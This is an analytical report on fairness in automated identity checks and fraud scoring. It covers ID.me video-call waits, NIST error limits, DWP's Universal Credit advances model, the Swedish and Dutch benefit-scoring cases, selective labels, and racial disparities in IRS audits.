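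ID.me told Congress that it had twice looked for a link between skin tone and failure on its automated route and found no statistically significant evidence of one. A result like this can mean no difference exists or the sample was too small to detect one. The company acknowledged that it had no general data on the error rates of the face-matching models it bought from other firms.

Fallback rates can vary greatly from one agency to another. ID.me's *MDOL Verification Summary Report 4.18.22* (2022) covers people who used the service for Maine's labour department from April 2021 to April 2022. Of the 11,807 people ID.me verified, 4,972 (42.1%) passed with a referee's help. This is about three times the company's general figure, possibly because states often gave ID.me their hardest cases, including claimants who had failed older checks.

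The Maine report also puts the "true pass rate", the share of genuine users who succeeded, at between 88.8% and 92.9%. ID.me has to estimate this because it can't be sure which of the people who failed and never came back were genuine. The higher figure excludes 579 unsuccessful applicants whom the company suspected of fraud, and the lower one counts them as genuine. Both exclude everyone who gave up partway. Counting the 204 of these whom ID.me considered genuine, and 126 whom it only suspected of fraud, would reduce the lower figure to 86.6%.

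Despite the extra work, a video call can be much better than no alternative. Mandel describes an older system at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, that relied mainly on data from credit bureaus and data brokers. Only 24% of taxpayers in Puerto Rico, where many people are poor and few use credit, could get through it. After the IRS added other routes, the figure rose to 79%. The new system introduced face matching as well as referees, so the referees may explain only part of the increase. But many of the people who now go to a video call would previously have had no online access.

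### How long people waited

According to data ID.me gave to the committees, the average wait for a video call in April 2021 was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states for which the company had figures. This wait began once a user had uploaded all the necessary documents and ended when a referee joined the call. Waits varied between states and over time.

| State | April 2021 | July 2021 | January 2022 |
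|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North Dakota | 575 minutes | 3 minutes | 89 minutes |
| Washington | 343 minutes | 2 minutes | 104 minutes |
| California | 281 minutes | 3 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Texas | 253 minutes | 3 minutes | 99 minutes |
| New York | 91 minutes | 3 minutes | 89 minutes |
| New Jersey | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Mississippi | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |

A person who failed the automated check in spring could lose most of a day waiting, while someone who failed it in summer might wait only a few minutes. By July, the average wait was five minutes or less in every state on the list, but in January 2022 it again exceeded an hour in most of them.

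The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis argued that these waits were hardest on people with low incomes. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021, and 23% had no desktop or laptop computer. Someone using a computer in a public library may not be able to stay for four hours. ID.me once let users book appointments but removed the option because it considered them inefficient.

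The committees also criticised the company for telling the IRS in April 2021 that waits were "about 2 hours as of today". That was about half the monthly average in most of the states it served, although a one-day figure can differ from a monthly average.

ID.me told Technical.ly, a technology news site, that the unprecedented number of people claiming unemployment benefits had caused the delays. It added that more than 80% of users verified themselves without help, typically in under ten minutes. ID.me also told Congress that it never refused anyone solely because the face match had failed. Only a referee could refuse an applicant. Agencies paid the company only for successful verifications and later logins, so it gained nothing by turning people away.

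ID.me argued that its service had helped people whose claims the states had already delayed. In July 2020, Florida invited about 52,000 claimants to use ID.me after the state's own fraud tools had flagged them. Only 26% tried, but 86% of those succeeded, and the state processed their claims within 24 hours. These roughly 11,600 people might otherwise have waited weeks for a manual review. Some of the claimants who never tried were probably impostors, but others may have been genuine claimants who missed the message or gave up.

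The data give little support to the committees' argument for in-person checks. The committees cited New Jersey's six-minute wait because the state had also hired another company to provide such checks, but its average wait rose to 95 minutes in January 2022, when claimants could also verify their identities in person. Mississippi had even shorter waits in April 2021. In-person checks may still help people without a phone or internet access, even if they don't shorten the wait for a video call.

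Estimating the burden on a group requires both its rejection rate and its waiting time. The GSA study measured rejection by group but didn't track what happened to people afterwards, and the congressional investigation didn't break down waits by group. As a rough illustration, if 26% of applicants in a poorer area and 13% in a richer one needed a referee, a four-hour wait would add an average of 62 minutes per applicant in the poorer area and 31 in the richer one. With a three-minute wait, both averages would be under a minute. Adding staff can therefore shrink the difference in waiting time even if the software still sends one group to review twice as often.

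### What the US standards require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version of its identity guidelines in July 2025. The volume on checking new applicants, SP 800-63A-4, sets limits on errors and covers what providers do when the automated process fails. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters most in the provisions on fallback.

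NIST requires providers to document how they handle errors and exceptions, but only recommends that they offer trusted referees. It also recommends that they accept "applicant references", people who can vouch for an applicant who, for example, is homeless or has lost documents in a disaster. Providers must accept these references for applicants under 18.

A provider that offers referees must train them, test their skills every year and tell the public how to reach them. It must also record why each applicant needed a referee and what the referee decided. A provider could use these records to calculate how many people fall back at each step. But the rules for referees set no maximum waiting time, so a provider could follow all of them and still keep people waiting as long as ID.me did in April 2021.

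The limits on errors are stricter for faces than for documents:

| Step | Limit for genuine users | Limit for impostors or forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Face match | Rejects no more than 1 in 100 | Accepts no more than 1 in 10,000 |
| Document validation | Rejects no more than 1 in 10 genuine documents | Accepts no more than 1 in 10 forged documents |
| Liveness test | No numerical limit | Accepts fewer than 7% of impostor attacks |

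If errors at the two steps are independent, a check that rejects genuine users at the limit for each step, 10% at one and 1% at the other, would reject 10.9% of them overall (1 − 0.90 × 0.99). This is close to the rate for Marmot, the best product in the GSA study. The 10.9% doesn't include people who fail the records check or the liveness test, or who can't take a clear photograph.

NIST also requires that biometric checks such as face matching perform no more than 25% worse for any group than for the whole population. If a face match wrongly rejects 0.6% of all genuine users, it can wrongly reject at most 0.75% of genuine users in any one group. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and they must use the same threshold for everyone.

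Under this standard, if the overall rejection rate were 1%, the limit for a group would be 1.25%. The GSA study had 576 people in its darkest skin-tone category, so those rates would mean about six and seven rejections. A test of that size couldn't reliably show whether a product met the standard.

The 25% limit also leaves out document validation, where the guidelines allow ten times as many wrongful rejections. For example, a service's face match might reject 1% of genuine users in every group, while its document check rejects 9% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of users and 19% of everyone else. The average for documents is 10%, so the service meets both limits, but it rejects 19.8% of genuine users in the smaller group and 9.9% in the larger one. Providers have to test every type of document they accept, which might reveal the cause, but no rule requires them to close the gap.

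In a companion volume on monitoring a running service, NIST recommends tracking the failure rate at each step, how long people take to finish and how many give up. It also recommends comparing these figures by ZIP code, region, age or sex, preferably without collecting more personal data. Mandel's analysis shows that such comparisons can be useful even when a provider knows only an applicant's ZIP code and result.

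The companion volume requires providers and agencies to have a complaints process that people can find and track, and staff who can override an automated decision on a complaint. Providers must also publish the results of their face-matching and document tests, but these would not show how many real applicants had to join a video call or how long they waited.

Earlier drafts of the guidelines used the word "equity" more than 30 times. According to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025), the final version removed it and refers to "customer experience" instead, while the Trump administration was ending diversity programmes across the government. The final text does include the numerical limit on differences between groups. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told reporters that organisations should still ask how many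 people are failing and why.

### Age checks that ask for documents

A website with a minimum age may not need to know who a user is, because software can estimate the user's age from a selfie and let through anyone who looks clearly old enough. The estimate can be wrong by several years, so an operator may add a safety margin and ask anyone whose estimated age falls within it for a document or other proof. This fallback affects young adults most.

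For example, a site with a minimum age of 16 might accept only people whose estimated age is at least 19. The invented figures below compare a group whose ages the software estimates correctly on average with one whose ages it underestimates by an average of one year. In both groups, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years.

| Actual age | Asked for more proof if the average estimate is correct | Asked for more proof if the average estimate is one year too low |
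|---:|---:|---:|
| 18 | 69% | 84% |
| 20 | 31% | 50% |
| 22 | 7% | 16% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Everyone in the table is old enough to use the site, so every request is a wrongful escalation. Reducing the margin would spare many of them, but it would also let more children through. The burden of a request also depends on which documents the person has available. A 20-year-old with a driving licence may need a minute to answer it, while one without any official document may lose access altogether.

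Australia tested this technology before a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025. The government's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) considered facial estimates as one step in a sequence, with stronger checks for people close to the age limit. It reported broadly consistent performance across demographic groups but noted that developers had little training data on Indigenous Australians. Australian law prevents platforms from making government identification the only way to prove age, so people without it should have another option. How evenly the system works across groups depends on how often each group needs that option and how hard it is to use.

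### Exam software that flags students

Universities use proctoring software to watch students through their webcams during online exams. The software looks for possible signs of cheating, such as a second person in the room or a student who leaves the screen, and refers flagged recordings to an instructor for review.

*Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) compared one such program's flags for university students. The program was significantly more likely to mark Black students and students with darker skin for review. It flagged women with the darkest skin far more often than men with a similar skin tone or lighter-skinned students of either sex.

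A difference in flags doesn't by itself show how many of the flagged students had cheated. Face detection is a plausible explanation unrelated to cheating. If the software loses track of a face in poor light, it may record that the student has left the exam. An identity check that can't find a face would normally ask for another photograph, but in proctoring software the same failure can lead to an accusation, and the student may not learn of it until an instructor has watched the recording.

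## Fraud scores that pick benefit claims for review

Benefit agencies can use a fraud score to choose which claims their staff examine. A person whose claim is scored as suspicious may notice only that a payment is late or that an official wants more evidence, whereas someone whose selfie fails an identity check will often know that something has gone wrong. Britain's Universal Credit advances model is a useful example because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures on which claimants the model refers and how often officials then refuse to pay them.

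### From request to decision

DWP used to pay advances only after a face-to-face appointment with the claimant. It later allowed online applications, which fraudsters exploited. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to MPs, Schofield, the department's most senior civil servant, cites an official estimate of about 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The department responded with several controls. The fraud-scoring model has been in use since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

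The model scores each request from the details of the claim. It learned to do this from the outcomes of past requests, so earlier mistakes by officials can affect its scores.

The employee who reviews a high-risk request doesn't see its score. The queue also contains DWP's control group, which includes requests that the model classified as low risk, so a request's presence in the queue doesn't prove that the model classified it as high risk. A claimant whose request is refused can appeal or ask again. DWP decides separately whether the person is entitled to Universal Credit.

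The low-risk requests also give the department a benchmark. DWP combines them with a random sample of high-risk requests and works out what share of this control sample officials refuse. In 2024–25, the share of refusals among the requests the model flagged was 2.9 times as high. A control sample made up half of flagged requests could not produce a figure above 2, because the flagged half alone would give the sample at least half of the model's hit rate. DWP has therefore presumably drawn or weighted the sample to match the real mix of requests. If so,

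catch rate = 2.9 × escalation rate.

A model that referred 1% of requests for review would catch about 2.9% of those an official would refuse. This is better than picking requests at random, but it would leave most of the problem cases to other controls.

DWP measures the burden on genuine claimants mainly by the median delay in payment, which was one day both for approved referrals and for requests stopped by other fraud controls. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it covers only requests that officials approved, so it leaves out genuine claimants who gave up or were wrongly refused. DWP also doesn't break the delay down by group.

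Referral has sometimes had more serious consequences. DWP used to pause Universal Credit claims that its AI tool had flagged while officials investigated them. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that the department stopped doing this routinely after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. The charity Z2K welcomed the change but told Big Issue that suspensions by DWP's review team could last for months, whether a person or a computer had started them.

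### Referrals and refusals by group

In July 2025, DWP published a statistical analysis of the requests that the model had scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone had made several requests, the analysts picked one at random. They compared groups using two ratios:

- The referral ratio is a group's escalation rate divided by that of a comparison group.
- The relative hit rate is the share of a group's referrals that ended in refusal, divided by the same share for the comparison group.

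The comparison group is always the one with the most requests. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Relative hit rate | Did the ratios agree, in DWP's view? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Yes |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | No |
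| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | No |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | No |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | No |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Yes |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Yes |

The highest ratio is for people aged 66 and over, who made up 0.1% of the requests. People in this age group can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit. DWP advises caution with this result.

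The figure still helps estimate how many people the model refers, which DWP keeps secret. No group can have an escalation rate above 100%, so if the rate for people aged 66 and over was 49.24 times the rate for those aged 35–44, the younger group's rate was at most about 2.0%, and the rate for people aged 55–65 was at most 5.7%.

The results suggest different problems for older claimants and non-UK nationals. The model referred people aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35–44, but officials refused a much smaller share of the older group's referred requests. This suggests that the model overestimated the risk in older people's requests. Non-UK nationals received more than twice as many referrals as UK nationals, but officials refused about the same share of referred requests in both groups, and the 3% difference was not statistically significant.

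DWP treats agreement between the two ratios as a sign that the model is working well. If the model refers a group more often and officials also refuse more of its referrals, the extra referrals may reflect a real difference in fraud risk. The department stresses that this wouldn't mean people in the group are more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and may imitate a certain kind of claimant. Genuine claimants of that kind are still more likely to face a review.

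The same test can miss a badly targeted group. Couples had a relative hit rate of 0.24 and people reporting an illness had one of 0.55, both lower than the 0.58 that DWP considered a problem for people aged 55–65. Both groups passed because the model also referred them less often than the comparison group. The model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, but these referrals led to only about 20% as many refusals per request scored (0.83 × 0.24).

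### Counting the wrongful referrals

Combining the two ratios comes closer to measuring how often a genuine claimant in one group goes to review compared with a genuine claimant in another, which neither ratio measures directly. If the model refers a share *e* of the comparison group's requests, and officials refuse a share *p* of those referrals, then the share of all the group's requests that are referred and then approved is *e*(1 − *p*).

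For another group with a referral ratio *R* and a relative hit rate *r*, the same share is *Re*(1 − *rp*). Dividing one by the other removes the unknown escalation rate:

ratio of wrongful referrals = *R* × (1 − *rp*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

DWP has published *R* and *r* but not *p*, the comparison group's hit rate. The table shows the result for three possible values.

| Group | Hit rate of 10% | Hit rate of 30% | Hit rate of 50% |
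|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.93 | 3.30 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.28 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| People reporting an illness | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

If the hit rate was 30%, the model wrongly referred non-UK nationals 2.30 times as often as UK nationals, and wrongly referred people aged 55–65 at 3.30 times the rate for those aged 35–44. Assuming a different hit rate would barely change the figure for non-UK nationals, because the two groups' hit rates are close. Results for people aged 16–24 passed DWP's test, but this group had about 50% more wrongful referrals per request than the comparison group.

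The result for couples depends much more on the missing hit rate for single claimants. If that rate was 30%, couples had 1.10 times as many wrongful referrals as single claimants, although the model referred couples less often overall. Couples had more wrongful referrals than single claimants only if the rate was above about 21%.

DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If officials would refuse a similar share of requests, the model's overall hit rate would be at most about 22% (2.9 × 7.5%). But a share of money can differ from a share of requests, and the estimate covers only advances that DWP paid. Couples may therefore have been slightly better or slightly worse off than single claimants. DWP could settle this by publishing the hit rates.

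These ratios are based on wrongful referrals per request scored, while the wrongful escalation rate is based on wrongful referrals per genuine user. The two measures give similar results when fraud is rare. If 5% of requests from one group and 10% from another were fraudulent, counting only genuine users would raise the second group's ratio by about 6%.

The calculation also relies on officials' decisions being right. DWP counts a referral as correct if an official refused payment, and in parts of its analysis it describes these requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". But an official may refuse a genuine claimant who can't find a document or doesn't understand what to send, and may approve a convincing fraudster.

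If such mistakes are more common for one group, that group's hit rate will look higher than it should. Suppose a third of the refusals for non-UK nationals were wrong and none of those for UK nationals were. If the hit rate among UK nationals were 30%, the ratio of wrongful referrals would be 2.6 instead of 2.3. Hiding the score from officials helps keep the model from influencing them, but it doesn't remove difficulties with language or paperwork.

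### Whether DWP should keep using the model

DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued that doing nothing would let fraudsters steal public money, while demanding full evidence from everyone would inconvenience every genuine claimant. Comparison with the old system supports this argument, because all people aged 55–65 would previously have had to attend an appointment. The model referred this group unusually often, but still sent at most 5.7% of them to review.

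The department also accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups, and promised to retrain it and then measure the differences again. Retraining could help older claimants if it corrects an overestimate of their risk. It may do less for non-UK nationals, whose referrals led to refusals about as often as those of UK nationals. To reduce the gap between these two groups, the department might need information that better separates genuine requests from fraudulent ones, or have to accept a lower catch rate.

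The auditors described both groups as over-referred. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* adds that these claimants were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence. A delay of one day may therefore understate the work required of them.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements, reached a more favourable conclusion. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that DWP has effective safeguards. The IMA visited DWP and saw classified information that it can't publish. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action.

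The IMA's assurance rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that the model adds points for being foreign. The model could still use other information that differs between UK and non-UK nationals. The IMA also found that the citizens it protects, who come from the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, were at no increased risk of disadvantage. DWP's ratio of 2.27 covers non-UK nationals from every country. Both findings could be true if the model refers Europeans less often than other foreign nationals, or if the IMA does not consider a referral a disadvantage in itself. Figures for Europeans alone would help to show which explanation is right.

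Critics object that DWP hasn't tested for most kinds of discrimination. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, and of these the analysis covers only age. The department asks new claimants optional questions about the others, but it analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the claimants referred by the model did. It did test nationality, reported illness and whether someone claims as part of a couple, but it warns against using these as substitutes for race, disability or marriage.

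This restriction prevents weak data from producing a misleading result, but it leaves possible discrimination undetected. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department could ask a random sample of claimants to answer the questions after it has made its decisions, though some might still decline.

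The gap in testing dates back to at least February 2024, when an internal DWP analysis found statistically significant differences for every characteristic it examined, but did not examine race or sex. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document through a freedom of information request. DWP had blacked out the details showing which age groups the model wrongly referred most often. The version published in July 2025 gives both ratios for each age group.

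In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls on the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. It says DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. DWP also withholds the model's architecture and the description of its development data from its public record of the tool, under an exemption for preventing crime. Some secrecy is reasonable because a fraudster who knew what the model looks for could avoid it. That argument is weaker for a group's overall hit rate, which would do little to help someone write a false claim.

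The size of the savings is also disputed. Schofield told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. That is less than £1.7 million a year, and Trendall reports that DWP did not say whether this exceeded the cost of building and running the model. Given these figures, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the tool was proportionate.

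The same letter implies about 2,300 refusals a year, which helps to estimate how many genuine claimants the model affects. If officials refused 30% of referrals, they would have reviewed about 7,800 requests a year and approved about 5,400. If they refused only 10%, they would have reviewed about 23,000 and approved about 21,000. Big Brother Watch puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year, so these referrals would be about 0.8% to 2.3% of the total. By the earlier formula, the model would catch roughly 2% to 7% of the requests that officials would refuse.

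DWP says the model has contributed to more than halving advances fraud. Schofield's letter gives estimates of £20–85 million in advances fraud for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud could have fallen sharply or not at all. DWP infers them from its wider fraud statistics because it has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud than the model caught directly. The controls may also have deterred some fraud, which a count of refused requests would not include.

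The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on 10 July 2026 about the promised assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the letter in September. A month later, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of these referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood replied in writing for the department that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (Spencer and Greenwood, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). She gave no group figures. Her answer is consistent with the department's use of the advances model only if a check by an official before payment doesn't count as a fraud investigation.

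### A trial for choosing full case reviews

The model for advances affects a single payment at the start of a claim. DWP is also testing AI for a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether people already on Universal Credit receive the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find overpayments, underpayments or fraud. Some claimants may therefore gain from a review, although they still have to provide the evidence.

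DWP began the programme in February 2022 with seven staff. The National Audit Office reports that 3,100 of the department's staff worked on it by April 2024, and that a contractor had added about 2,600 more by January 2025. They reviewed 1.15 million claims between August 2022 and March 2025. That averages more than 400,000 a year, probably many times the number of referrals the advances model makes.

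In 2024–25, the reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked, below the 24% that DWP had expected. In a separate random sample, which DWP uses for its annual fraud statistics, 24% of claims were incorrect. These rates do not show whether choosing claims at random would work better than the existing method, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. A fair comparison would apply the same minimum error to both.

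Better targeting could reduce the number of people who face an unnecessary review. At a hit rate of 20%, DWP has to review five claims to find one that is wrong. At 40%, it would find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. By October 2025 the department was developing a model to help detect and correct fraud and error in existing claims, along with three others aimed at specific types of fraud.

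IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. The department said the model would only help select cases and staff would make every decision. Researchers warned it could disadvantage some claimants. Big Brother Watch says DWP's analyses of several pilot tools had already found differences by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness.

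The scale of the programme matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose DWP reviews 400,000 claims and finds errors in 20% of them, leaving 320,000 people whose claims were correct. If a group makes up 10% of claimants and the model picks its members at the same rate as everyone else, about 32,000 of those people will be in the group. If the model picks them twice as often, and reviews find errors at the same rate, the number rises to about 58,000. A ratio smaller than the one for non-UK nationals in the advances model could therefore affect tens of thousands of people.

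DWP could also use the trial to collect better evidence before it uses the model widely. If staff reviewed a random sample of claims alongside those the model chose, and applied the same standard to both, the department could estimate each group's base rate and catch rate as well as its hit rate. The random sample would need to be large. With a 20% error rate, 1,500 random reviews would give a margin of error of about two percentage points for all claimants, but about nine points for a group with only 75 people in the sample.

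### Swedish parents and Dutch students

Agencies in Sweden and the Netherlands also used fraud scores to choose people for checks, and both stopped after outsiders examined the effects on different groups. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to score parents' claims for a benefit for staying home with a sick child, and sent the claims with the highest scores to fraud investigators.

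In November 2024, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the Swedish system disproportionately targeted marginalised groups, as Computer Weekly reports. They used data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency, covering about 6,000 investigations from 2017. The agency had chosen about 1,000 of these at random, so the data included people the model would not have selected, who don't appear in an ordinary record of referrals.

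The journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. It was also worse at finding men and richer people who had made false claims. DWP's two ratios can't show whether its model misses more fraud in some groups than in others, because both cover only the requests that the model flagged.

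Försäkringskassan said its system complied with Swedish law. Sweden's data protection authority began looking into the model in 2025, and in November it announced that Försäkringskassan no longer used it.

The Dutch education agency, DUO, used a much simpler system from 2012 to 2023. Students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who had only pretended to move out. The system calculated a risk score from a student's age, their type of education and the distance between their address and their parents' home. Younger students, vocational students and students who lived near their parents received higher scores. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate, often with a home visit.

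The score did not use nationality or ethnic origin. But in 2023, Dutch journalists reported that about 97% of the accused students represented by a group of lawyers came from migrant backgrounds. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, so this figure alone can't show how the system treated everyone.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) later used much broader data in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. They studied more than 250,000 students and found differences between those with a non-European migration background and those of Dutch origin. A student's type of education and distance from their parents were indirect signs of origin. The Dutch case therefore makes the IMA's finding about nationality less reassuring. An agency has to measure the results for each group even if its model never receives the group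 as an input.

In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for discrimination in how DUO, its student finance agency, had selected students for checks. This was a few years after a scandal in which tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In November 2024, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students for fines and for grants it had taken back. Because the selection had been discriminatory, it did not require the students to prove that they had lived away from home.

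## How past investigations decide who is flagged next

An agency that builds a fraud-scoring model usually trains it on cases its staff have already investigated. Those records include the fraud that investigators found but not fraud by people they never checked. If the agency investigated one group more often, that group will account for more of the recorded fraud, even if its members are no more dishonest than anyone else.

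Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem. A label is the recorded answer for a training case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases got one. In a bail example from *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't learn whether that person would have returned for trial. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only certain patients go on to have the definitive test.

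### Equal fraud, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The agency investigates a random 20% of group A and a random 5% of group B, and its investigators never make mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claimants who commit fraud | 50 | 50 |
| Claimants investigated | 200 | 50 |
| Frauds recorded, on average | 10 | 2.5 |
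| Recorded frauds ÷ all claimants | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| Recorded frauds ÷ investigated claimants | 5.0% | 5.0% |

These records can bias a model, depending on how its developers treat the 1,750 people nobody investigated. If the developers count all of these people as honest, group A will look four times as risky as group B. If they leave these people out of the data, the model will correctly estimate the same fraud rate for both groups.

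The first choice can create a feedback loop. Suppose the agency divides next year's 250 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud. Group A will get 200 again and group B will get 50, so the original imbalance will continue indefinitely. If the agency instead investigates whichever group has the higher score, all 250 investigations will go to group A. Investigators will find about 12 or 13 frauds there and none in group B, and the new records will seem to confirm the score.

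Leaving out the uninvestigated people is safe in this example because the agency chose whom to investigate at random within each group. Real investigators often act on suspicion. Suppose 100 people in each group behave in a way that investigators notice but don't record. In each group, 30 of these 100 commit fraud, compared with 20 of the other 900. Investigators check the suspicious people first. In group A, they check all 100 of them and 100 other people. In group B, they check only 50 people, all of them suspicious.

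| Fraud rate the model learns | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uninvestigated people counted as honest | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Uninvestigated people left out | 16.1% | 30.0% |
| True rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Counting uninvestigated people as honest still makes group A look riskier, but leaving them out now makes group B look riskier, because investigators checked only group B's most suspicious members.

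*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) models police officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker evidence than white ones and who notice behaviour that the records omit. The more biased these officers are, the lower the risk that a model trained only on completed searches assigns to Black pedestrians. The paper calls this "bias reversal". The usual bias against Black pedestrians returns if developers assume that everyone the police didn't search was carrying no contraband, or if they train the model to predict whom an officer would search.

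Bias reversal doesn't make a model fair, since its estimates can still be too high for everyone. The proof also assumes that searches produce accurate results. If officers plant evidence on members of one group, or benefit officials wrongly deny their claims, the labels are biased.

Developers can try to correct for selection by giving more weight to investigated people who resemble those nobody investigated. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow precise estimates: the recorded information accounts for how investigators chose cases, and every kind of case had some chance of selection. If an agency never checks a certain kind of claimant, the second assumption fails and the agency has no results for those claimants to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels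 in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when investigators used only recorded information.

### Race and US tax audits

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where the tax agency (the IRS) uses automated scores to choose many of its audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of those returns.

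The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each person was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For a first name *F*, surname *S* and area *G*, the odds that a person is Black are

odds = [P(Black) ÷ P(not Black)] × *r*(*F*) × *r*(*S*) × *r*(*G*),

where *r* is how common each feature is among Black people divided by how common it is among everyone else. For example, suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, and a person's first name, surname and area are respectively two, three and two times as common among Black people. The probability that this person is Black is about 62%. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, names and areas are unrelated, which is not strictly true.

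The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method splits each return between the groups, so the person above would count as 0.62 of a Black taxpayer and 0.38 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 100%. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that the first method was likely to understate the gap and the second to overstate it. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

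On this evidence, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants of any race more often than most taxpayers. But even among claimants, it audited Black people 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. It also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts.

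### How the choice of target changed who was audited

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed data that didn't depend on whom the IRS already suspected, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. They trained models with different targets on the EITC claims among these audits, then compared whom each model would select if the IRS audited the same share of claimants as before, about 1.45%. They also ranked returns by the errors the random audits had found, to show whom the IRS would select if its predictions were perfect.

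| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---:|---:|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

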